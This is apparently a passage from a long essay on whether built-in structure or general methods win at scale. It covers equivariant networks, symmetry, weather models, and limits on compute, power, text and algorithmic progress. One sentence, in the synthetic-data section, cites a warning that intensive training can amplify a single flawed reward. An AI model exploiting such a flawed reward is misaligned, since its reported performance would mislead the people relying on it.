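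The study tested only models that fit on one processor with 40 GB of memory, so the largest eSEN had just 3.7 million parameters, while the largest unconstrained network had 79 million. The fitted floor is approximately zero, but if the true floor is higher, eSEN will reach it first and its lead will shrink.

The study's most awkward omission is the ordinary transformer. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh tried one on the raw coordinates, but its learning curves levelled off almost at once, which they attribute to unstable training, and they left it out of the comparison. A supporter of general methods could fairly say that the study excludes the design most worth scaling, and that better training might have fixed the problem, as it did for vision transformers on small image datasets. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also left out a form of pretraining that other researchers use with unconstrained models, in which a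 network learns to remove noise from atomic positions.

### A study in which the gap stayed constant

In *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024) compared a standard transformer with an equivariant one of similar design. The models had to predict where solid objects will be a moment later as they fall and collide. The researchers simulated 400,000 scenes with 3 to 10 objects each, and trained both models with compute budgets from 10^16 to 10^19 operations.

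The fitted exponents relating loss to compute were 0.268 for the standard transformer and 0.236 for the equivariant one, and their uncertainty ranges overlapped. The equivariant model's loss was about half the standard model's at every compute budget. On the standard model's curve, halving the loss takes about 13 times as much compute, so the built-in symmetry was worth roughly that multiple of compute at every budget.

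Brehmer and colleagues then fixed compute at 10^18 operations and varied the amount of training data. The equivariant model's advantage was largest with little data, but the standard transformer did just as well when it trained on a small data set thousands of times, with new random rotations on each pass. When there was enough data to use every example only once, the rotations made no difference and the equivariant model kept its twofold lead.

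That lead might disappear if measured in training time. Brehmer and colleagues counted theoretical operations, and two models with the same count could differ tenfold in training time, partly because the software for the equivariant one was less efficient. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's measurements in hours remove this doubt for molecules but not for colliding objects.

Several differences could explain why one study found a widening gap and the other a constant one. Brehmer and colleagues changed little except equivariance, while the four molecular networks also differ in how much geometry each message carries. If only the effect of guaranteed equivariance is compared, the results are closer than they look, since the change from 0.142 to 0.173 is much smaller than the change to 0.403. Both transformers also had exact facts built in. Half of their attention was restricted to parts of the same object,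 and the output stage forced each object to move as a rigid body, which improved accuracy substantially in early trials. This may have reduced the remaining benefit of rotational symmetry.

The choice of training data matters too. Keane and colleagues trained an invariant, an equivariant and an unconstrained network for materials on 10,000 to 1.16 million structures, selected in ten different ways. For a single network, the exponent varied by a factor of 1.6 to 2 depending on how they chose the structures. The equivariant network normally beat the invariant one, but it did worse with 10,000 structures spread evenly over chemical formulas. Fitted floors could also be falsely close to zero.

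Ngo and Ravanbakhsh gave all four networks the same data, so selection can't explain how the networks ranked on it. The exponents for data of the unconstrained network and eSEN also differ by a factor of 2.4, which is more than the variation that Keane and colleagues found. The gap between the unconstrained network and EGNN is within that variation, so another collection of molecules might reverse it.

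### Training on only some rotations

Augmentation works when the designer knows the symmetry and can generate every rotation. But a robot might practise with objects in only a few positions and later encounter them in others. *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (Wang, 2026) tests whether more data from a few positions can make up for the missing ones.

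Part of the advantage of a rotation-equivariant network can be proved mathematically. When its input is rotated, its prediction rotates by exactly the same amount. If the correct answer does too, the distance between the two stays the same, because rotation doesn't change lengths. The network's error on an input is therefore the same in orientations it never trained on as in those it did.

Wang trained small networks to predict how a cloud of points moves, using orientations within a 90-degree range. A model that always predicted no change would have an error of 1.

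| Training examples | Equivariant, any orientation | Ordinary, trained range | Ordinary, all orientations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 2.03 |
| 128 | 0.65 | 0.33 | 1.66 |
| 512 | 0.43 | 0.22 | 3.15 |

The ordinary network, which had seven times as many parameters, did better within the trained range but was worse than useless outside it. With longer training on more examples, its error over all orientations fell to about 0.6 at 2,048 examples, then rose to 0.96 at 8,192 as it fitted the trained range more closely.

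With rotated copies from the whole range, the ordinary network's average error fell towards the equivariant network's and eventually below it, although its predictions never became exactly consistent across orientations. More varied data therefore largely replaced the built-in symmetry, which more data of the same kind had not done. The equivariant network's own error of 0.43 is mediocre, and its symmetry extended its existing ability to new positions without improving that ability. Both networks were tiny models that ran on a laptop.

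Large general models don't always learn an exact symmetry on their own. Rezaee cites an experiment in which researchers asked a language model the same question about the same graph, but described the graph in different words. The wording changed the model's accuracy by between 4.8 and 61.8 percentage points, depending on the task. In image recognition, *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2022) found that a network's size, data and training recipe can affect how well it learns a symmetry more than its architecture does. But all the types of network studied followed the symmetry less closely on new pictures than on their training pictures.

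### How much data a symmetry saves, and what a wrong one costs

In theory, building a symmetry with n equivalent positions into a network should cut the data it needs by a factor of about n, because each example counts as n examples. Adly (2026), in *Measuring the Symmetry-Data Exchange Rate*, tested this on an artificial task. Points lie on a ring that alternates between two labels, and the pattern repeats n times around the ring. The symmetric network averages its output over the n equivalent rotations of each point.

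With n = 12, the network with built-in structure reached 80 percent accuracy with 400 examples, while an ordinary network needed 6,400. That 16-fold saving is near the predicted 12-fold, but the estimate is rough because Adly tried only sample sizes that doubled each time. Across all the values of n, the more careful of two statistical analyses couldn't rule out that the saving doesn't grow with n, and a repeat with more closely spaced sample sizes was inconclusive.

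To test the effect of a wrong symmetry, Adly gave another network the same averaging but with rotations 0.7 times the correct size. As n grew, this network needed clearly more data than the one with the right symmetry. Adly also states in the abstract that a wrong symmetry is worse than none. The central estimate is in that direction, but its uncertainty range includes the possibility of no difference.

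Built-in structure can still do harm if it is wrong, because it can set a minimum error rate that more data or compute won't reduce. Suppose a designer guarantees that a digit-reading network gives the same answer when a picture is turned upside down. The network then gives a 6 and a 9 the same answer, and if the two are equally common it gets half of them wrong. Leaving out a relevant property can also create a minimum error rate. Keane and colleagues suggest that their three networks may be unable to distinguish some materials because none of them takes magnetism into account.

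A true symmetry creates no such floor, but its advantage can fade. Patel and Soltanalian (2026), in *The Structure Gap*, prove this for a simple case, in which a method has to recover a signal from m noisy measurements. One method knows how the instrument mixes the signal. The other must learn it from N examples, and its average error exceeds the first method's by the fraction

m / (N − m − 1)

With 32 measurements, the learner's error is twice as large after 65 examples, 10 percent larger after 353 and 1 percent larger after 3,233. The gap never fully closes, but it soon becomes too small to matter for most purposes.

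Built-in structure can help more on kinds of cases that were absent from training. Patel and Soltanalian trained neural networks to decide whether a path connects two points in a graph of 8 points, then tested them on graphs of 24. A generic network's accuracy fell from 98 to 73 percent, while the accuracy of a network that passes messages along the graph's connections fell from 99.97 to 95 percent. Breadth-first search, a textbook algorithm for the problem, is always right. The researchers deliberately chose a weak generic network to isolate the effect of withholding structure. A language model that can write and run programs could write the search algorithm, though they would count such a system as having access to the structure.

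### Weather forecasts with and without equations

In weather forecasting, physicists know the equations for moving air but can't solve them finely enough to follow every cloud. *Neural general circulation models for weather and climate* (Kochkov et al., 2024) describes Google's NeuralGCM, which combines a conventional solver with a neural network. The solver handles the large-scale motion of the atmosphere. In each column of air, the network estimates the effects of clouds, radiation and other processes too small for the solver's grid. The developers trained the two parts together on forecasts of up to five days.

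NeuralGCM was competitive with purely learned models for forecasts of 1 to 10 days, and with the European weather centre's ensemble, the leading conventional system, for 1 to 15 days. But Google DeepMind's GenCast (2024), a purely learned model with no equations for the air, soon beat the European ensemble on 97.2 percent of 1,320 measures. In November 2025 Google reported that GenCast's successor, WeatherNext 2, beat it on 99.9 percent of variables and forecast times.

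These scores don't isolate the value of the equations. GenCast works on a much finer grid than NeuralGCM's ensemble version, and no one has compared the two approaches with matched resolution, data and compute. The learned models also benefit from physics indirectly, because they train mainly on a record of past weather that the European centre reconstructed with a physical model to fill the gaps between observations. Still, the scores are evidence that the best forecaster doesn't have to contain the equations.

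Simulating climate over decades is more demanding, because small errors can accumulate until the simulated atmosphere drifts. NeuralGCM stayed realistic over several decades when given the sea temperatures, although it didn't extrapolate to much warmer climates. ACE2, a learned climate model that Watt-Meyer and colleagues introduced in 2024, also runs stably for very long periods. It has no solver, but its designers built in the exact rules that the total mass of dry air stays constant and that moisture has to balance.

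### Exact facts, rules of thumb and general devices

None of these experiments shows an exact symmetry becoming a handicap. On molecules, the advantage of the most structured network grew with compute. On colliding objects it stayed roughly constant, and in Patel and Soltanalian's theorem it shrinks towards zero without turning negative. Sutton's essay therefore goes too far in suggesting that built-in knowledge inevitably holds progress back.

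The plateaus in Sutton's own examples mostly involve rules of thumb that are wrong in some cases, such as formulas for judging chess positions. His warning holds up well for this kind of knowledge.

Attention belongs to neither group, because it contains no facts about chess, speech or molecules. Sutton and his critics both allow general devices like this. Such devices aren't always enough, as the failed transformer on molecules shows. The people who choose them also still shape what a system learns easily.

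A symmetry can be exact in one part of a task and false in another. In Wang's simulation of a robot pushing a block, rotating the scene doesn't change the physics while the block is in the open, but once the block touches a wall of the square table, only quarter turns preserve the physics. Even when a symmetry is exact, building it into a network may not be worthwhile. Specialised networks take effort to design and can run slowly, and AlphaFold 3 did well without equivariance in its final stage.

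### Sutton's reply about scale

Sutton could answer that all these tests stop far below the scale at which he expects general methods to win. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's largest unconstrained network used about 4 × 10^17 operations, counting six per parameter per atom. Brehmer and colleagues stopped at 10^19 operations, and they compare this with about 10^25 for the largest language models of 2024, a million times more. They make no claim beyond the range they tested.

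Their results don't rule out that he is right. The standard transformer's best-fit exponent was slightly larger, and if both curves continued exactly, they would meet near 10^27 operations. But the exponents are uncertain enough that the curves might never meet.

On molecules, the structured networks have the larger exponents, so more compute widens their lead unless their scaling curves flatten first. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's fits imply that the unconstrained network would need about 3 × 10^21 operations to reach the loss that eSEN reaches with 10^17. A large laboratory could afford that much compute. But the same fits imply that the network would also need roughly 200 times as much training data, and each new sample requires a quantum-mechanical calculation.

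## Whether computation, data and money will last

Chemists can use extra computation to produce more training data by running more quantum-mechanical calculations. Developers of language models can't get more human text that way, and larger training runs also need more chips, electricity and money. Even if a scaling curve has no upper limit, progress along it stops when one of these resources runs out.

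### How long a hundredfold increase takes

Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months. The rate was roughly sixfold a year in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Some signs of further slowing have appeared since 2024, but they aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

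At 2.5-fold a year, a hundredfold increase takes

ln(100) / ln(2.5) = 5.0 years

At the 2023 rate it would take 2.6 years. The millionfold increase in Ord's argument would take 15 years at the current rate.

Training runs have grown faster than the chip supply. Epoch AI earlier estimated that the compute used to train frontier language models has risen about fivefold a year since 2020. If that continued while chip supply grew 2.5-fold a year, the largest run's share of the supply would double every year, and a share that started at 1 percent would reach 100 percent in less than seven years. The leading laboratories still have room to take a larger share, because other companies use much of the world's AI compute. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in 2025 while the global stock tripled.

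### Cheaper computation and bigger budgets

Sutton's premise is that computation keeps getting cheaper, which is different from companies buying more of it. In *Trends in Machine Learning Hardware* (2023), Hobbhahn, Heim and Aydos found that computation per dollar on machine-learning chips doubled every 2.1 years. At that rate, a fixed budget buys a hundred times more computation after 14 years. Reaching the same increase in five years would require spending to rise about 19-fold, because cheaper chips would provide only a factor of about 5. The price trend predates the current boom and may have changed, but most of the recent growth in compute has probably come from larger budgets.

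Budgets can't keep growing at the recent pace for long. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Its spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. Another four years of fourfold growth would take Anthropic's annual spending from about $40 billion to $10 trillion, roughly a third of US economic output.

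The companies that build most of the data centres are also reaching the limit of what they can pay for from their own income. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter. After that, they would have to draw on savings, borrow or find new investors, all of which would become harder if AI revenue disappoints.

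Electricity could limit growth even if funding continues. OpenAI tripled its data-centre power in 2025 to quadruple its computing power, so computation per watt improved by about a third. If efficiency keeps improving at that rate, a hundredfold increase in computation over five years would need about 24 times as much power. Epoch AI estimates that AI computing now draws tens of gigawatts. From 30 gigawatts, a 24-fold increase would bring the total to about 700, around a fifth of the electricity the world now generates. Utilities are unlikely to add that much for AI in five years, so either efficiency will have to improve faster or the growth in computation will slow.

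### How much human text is left

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos and colleagues, 2024), also from Epoch AI, estimated the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 percent interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The figure excludes low-quality text and allows for training on the rest several times. The paper expected developers to use all of it in a single training run between 2026 and 2032.

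A hundredfold increase in compute could be enough to exhaust the supply of text. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens in 2025. Under Hoffmann's rule, a hundred times more compute requires ten times more text, or 360 trillion tokens. Developers train models on more text for their size than the rule specifies, because a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run. Patel and Han write that frontier models use up to 100 times more.

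Running out of new text might have little effect on a model's average loss. In the corrected version of Hoffmann's formula, the term for limited text adds 0.075 to Chinchilla's loss but only about 0.010 to the loss of a model trained on 300 trillion tokens, so more text of the same kind could lower that model's loss by at most about 0.010. This estimate extrapolates the formula to about 200 times Chinchilla's data, and the original coefficients give 0.036 instead of 0.010. A small change in average loss can also hide a large gap in rare knowledge, such as a laboratory technique that only a few web pages describe.

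### Training when text is scarce

The simplest response is to use the same text again. Muennighoff and colleagues (2023) trained about 400 models for *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* and fitted a formula for the value of repeated text. If a model reads U tokens of text and then repeats them R times, the result is about as good as training once on

U × (1 + 15.4 × (1 − e^(−R/15.4)))

tokens of new text.

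| Passes through the text | Equivalent amount of new text |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 times |
| 4 | 3.7 times |
| 16 | 10.6 times |
| 40 | 15.2 times |
| No limit | 16.4 times |

Training on the same text four times is almost as good as training on four times as much text, but after about 40 passes, further repetition adds little. The estimate of 300 trillion tokens already allows for repetition, so developers can't get another 16-fold increase by repeating text.

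Different training methods can get more from each token. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained models on only 200 million tokens, with no limit on computation. With ordinary settings, larger models and more passes eventually made the loss worse, because the models memorised the text. When the researchers increased weight decay, a penalty that keeps a network's weights small, to about 30 times its usual strength, the loss fell steadily as the models grew. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained models lowered it further. By extrapolation, they estimated that with unlimited computation the combined method would need about a fifth as much text as their baseline to reach the same loss. A single model trained to imitate the group, at an eighth of the group's total size, kept 83 percent of the benefit of averaging.

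Kim and colleagues predict from fitted curves that the saving persists with more text, but 200 million tokens is about a millionth of the estimated stock. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025) describes another way to use extra computation to make up for limited data. Its models learned to fill in randomly hidden words, so each pass through the text was a new exercise, and they kept learning well for about 100 passes. They needed more computation than ordinary models to reach the same loss, which matters less when text is the scarcer resource.

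Filtering makes the data shortage worse, because a developer who keeps only the best tenth of a collection has to repeat it ten times as often for the same amount of training. Patel and Han cite recent experiments in which training on heavily filtered text for dozens of passes gave worse results than training on a larger collection of lower average quality.

### What synthetic data can add

Synthetic data is training material that a model or another program produces. Sutton's new laboratory rejects it, and a good argument against relying on it is that a model writing only from what it has learned can't supply facts it never saw. But models often fail to learn facts that are in their training text, and rewriting that text can help them learn those facts.

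Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2* technical report (2025) compared training on repeated text with training on reworded text. A model trained on the same encyclopedic text ten times answered about 24 percent of a set of factual questions correctly. A model trained once on each of ten different rewritings answered about 29 percent correctly. The facts and the number of passes were the same, so the gain came from the varied wording.

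In *Synthetic Continued Pretraining*, Yang and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to turn a small collection of books and articles, about 1.3 million tokens, into 455 million tokens of discussion about how the people and things in them are related. A smaller model's accuracy on questions about the collection rose from 39 to 56 percent, roughly linearly with the logarithm of the amount of synthetic text. GPT-4 itself scored 51 percent without access to the collection, so the smaller model had not simply copied GPT-4's knowledge. The extra computation produced useful data, but only for learning what was already in the collection.

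*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 1,000 training runs. With large amounts of data, a mixture of one-third rewritten and two-thirds natural web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than natural text alone. Rewritten text on its own was no faster than natural text, and textbook-style text written by a model did notably worse in many subjects. These results suggest that synthetic text works better as a supplement to natural text than as a replacement for it.

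Replacing all human text with model output can ruin the models trained on it. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained each generation of a model on the previous generation's output, and the text degenerated into nonsense. Rare material disappears first. If one document in 1,000 mentions a certain fact, a random sample of 1,000 documents has a 37 percent chance of not including it, and no later generation can recover the fact from that sample.

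Developers can avoid model collapse by keeping the human text. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) proved in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that, for a simple linear model, replacing the training data with each generation's output makes the error grow in proportion to the number of generations. If the output is instead added to all the earlier data, the error never exceeds 1.64 times its starting value. They saw the same contrast in small language models.

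Synthetic data can go beyond human text when something outside the model checks it. A proof checker can confirm a theorem that nobody had proved before, and AlphaProof learned from many such proofs. RL environments provide checks for other tasks, and 机器之心 reports that Anthropic runs thousands of them. But people have to design the checks, and Kaplan warns that intensive training can amplify the effects of a single flawed reward.

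Patel and Han did not test synthetic data. They say the main source of progress in pretraining will stall if synthetic data can't expand the training text without harming performance, though they have no particular reason to expect this. The published experiments suggest that it can expand a fixed collection of text several times over, but they don't show that it can do so a hundred times over at the scale of a frontier model.

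### Progress from better algorithms

Slower growth in chips matters less if better methods keep reducing the computation a model needs. Kaplan said in December 2026 that algorithmic progress had dominated recent gains in capability, and that most of the year's Claude models used under 10^26 operations. This is strong evidence that methods do keep reducing it. The largest training run that Epoch AI had previously recorded, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, used about 5 × 10^26 operations. According to 机器之心, Kaplan also suggested that a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 operations in one run.

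backslashN (2026) writes in *backslashN's Shortform* that the figure includes RL as well as pretraining. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov points out that "most" leaves room for the strongest models to have used more. Kaplan's statement therefore doesn't show that Anthropic has stopped scaling up its largest runs. Nesov guesses that the company's next large model will use about 1.5 × 10^27 operations.

A training run of 10^26 operations is small for the hardware now available. Epoch AI has described an Anthropic data centre in Indiana with the computing power of about 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips. That many chips, running at 40 percent of their top speed, could finish the run in just over four days. That leaves nearly the whole year for experiments, synthetic data and serving customers.

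*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year. If compute also grows 2.5-fold a year, effective compute grows 15-fold, and a millionfold increase takes about five years instead of the 15 it would take through compute growth alone. The sixfold rate is double the threefold rate of algorithmic progress in the Epoch estimate that Ord used, and such estimates depend heavily on which models and benchmarks researchers compare.

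These gains count against the view that more computation is enough by itself, because people, and more recently AI systems, had to find better methods. Most of those methods are general, however, so the gains count much less against Sutton. The improvements in model design between 2019 and 2025 that Patel and Han tested include better optimisers (the procedures that adjust the weights), ways of representing word order, and starting values for the weights, none of which contain facts about grammar, chemistry or chess.

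Data selection, which gave the larger gains in their experiments, involves more human judgement, but it too has become more automated. The 2019 collection consisted of web pages that users of the forum Reddit had linked to and voted for. A 2025 collection was built using a classifier trained to predict which text would most improve a model. Ryan Greenblatt suggests that AI systems could run many such experiments themselves, so this kind of progress may speed up.

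### Whether algorithmic gains depend on scale

Multiplying 2.5 by 6 assumes that algorithms would have improved just as fast without the growth in computation. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) gives reasons to doubt this. Earlier work had estimated that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. When the researchers removed important innovations from small models one at a time, those innovations accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Other innovations described in the literature added less than another factor of ten.

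Most of the missing gain came from replacing LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time, with transformers. Transformers had a better scaling exponent, so their advantage grew with compute. For example, an advantage that starts at twofold and doubles with each tenfold increase in compute reaches 64-fold after five such increases. When they included such effects, Gundlach and colleagues could explain a gain of about 6,930-fold at the frontier, most of it from this change. Small models improved far less. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, which draws on their study, estimates that all other improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018 total perhaps tenfold.

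The transformer has less built-in structure than an LSTM, which processes words strictly in order. Sutton would expect its growing advantage, which also shows that a better method can change the slope of the curve. But if computation had stopped growing in 2017, researchers would have gained much less from the transformer.

A pause in the growth of compute might slow algorithmic progress only modestly from one year to the next. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers. A developer trains a model with 3 × 10^25 operations, and the previous year's algorithms would have needed 10^26 to match it, a 3.3-fold gain in efficiency. If the developer instead trains the new algorithms with last year's budget of 10^25, the old ones would need 2.5 × 10^25 to match them, so fixing the budget reduces the measured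 gain to 2.5-fold. Davidson thinks the effect is probably also small for real companies if they measure their progress every few months, and asks them to publish the data that would settle it.

Finding better algorithms also takes computation, because researchers have to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by Greenblatt in which the rate of progress is proportional to

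labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Ten times more labour, whether from people or AI, makes progress only 3.5 times as fast if research compute stays the same, but ten times as fast if compute also grows tenfold. METR attributed about 80 percent of Anthropic's acceleration to AI. Tadepalli argues that the company would have expanded its research compute as AI made its researchers more productive, and that allowing for this cuts AI's share to less than half. The exponents behind these estimates are assumptions, but because progress depends on compute as well as labour, efficiency gains can't be counted on to continue at full speed if the supply of chips stalls.

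### What the models cost to run

Recent gains would also be fragile if they came from spending ever more on each answer. Ord considers this using METR's time horizons, which measure the length of the tasks that agents can do. If that length and the cost of doing the tasks both triple each year, agents cost the same fraction of a human wage as before. If costs grow faster than task length, the best agents become less competitive with human workers. Ord found moderate evidence in a METR chart that the hourly cost of the best agents was rising exponentially.

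Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* takes the opposite view. A more detailed analysis on the organisation's blog estimated the cost of individual attempts at METR's tasks from the number of tokens used. On tasks near the models' 50 percent horizon, successful attempts cost roughly 3 percent of what a person would cost, and this percentage didn't rise from one frontier model to the next. Capping the cost of each task at 1/32 of the human cost barely slowed progress, and horizons doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months across the different caps.

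The two analyses disagree mainly because Ord divided the budget a model needs to reach its full horizon by the horizon's length. That budget has to cover the longest tasks the model completes, which take people much longer than the horizon. GPT-5 completed one- to two-hour tasks at a median cost of $1.29, but it needed a budget of more than $10 per task to reach a horizon in that range. Redwood's method is the better guide to whether a typical task is affordable.

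Its main weakness is that it counts only successful attempts, which may be unusually cheap. Including failures raised the estimates for some reasoning models but produced no upward trend. At a 50 percent success rate, a user needs two attempts on average, so if failures cost as much as successes, the model costs about 6 percent of what a person does. Someone also has to check the results, and for work without automatic tests, checking could cost more than running the model.

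Even at a constant percentage of what a person would cost, longer tasks cost more. If a person costs $100 an hour, 3 percent is $6 for a two-hour task and $81 for a 27-hour one. So Ord is right that frontier tasks use more and more computation, but the value of the work has risen with the cost.

Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a fixed level of ability falls very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. OpenAI's o4-mini needed 43 million output tokens to score about 27 percent on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, in April 2025. GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million that December, at about a third of the cost. Epoch cautions that the decline could slow, and that small models trained to imitate larger ones may do better on benchmarks than in ordinary use.

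Even affordable agents need chips to run on. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that the world's capacity to run them grew 4.6-fold in the year examined, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. But according to Sevilla's *Is a compute crunch coming?*, demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply. If that continues, developers will have to choose between using scarce chips to serve customers and to train the next model, and the price of using AI could rise even as each answer takes less computation.
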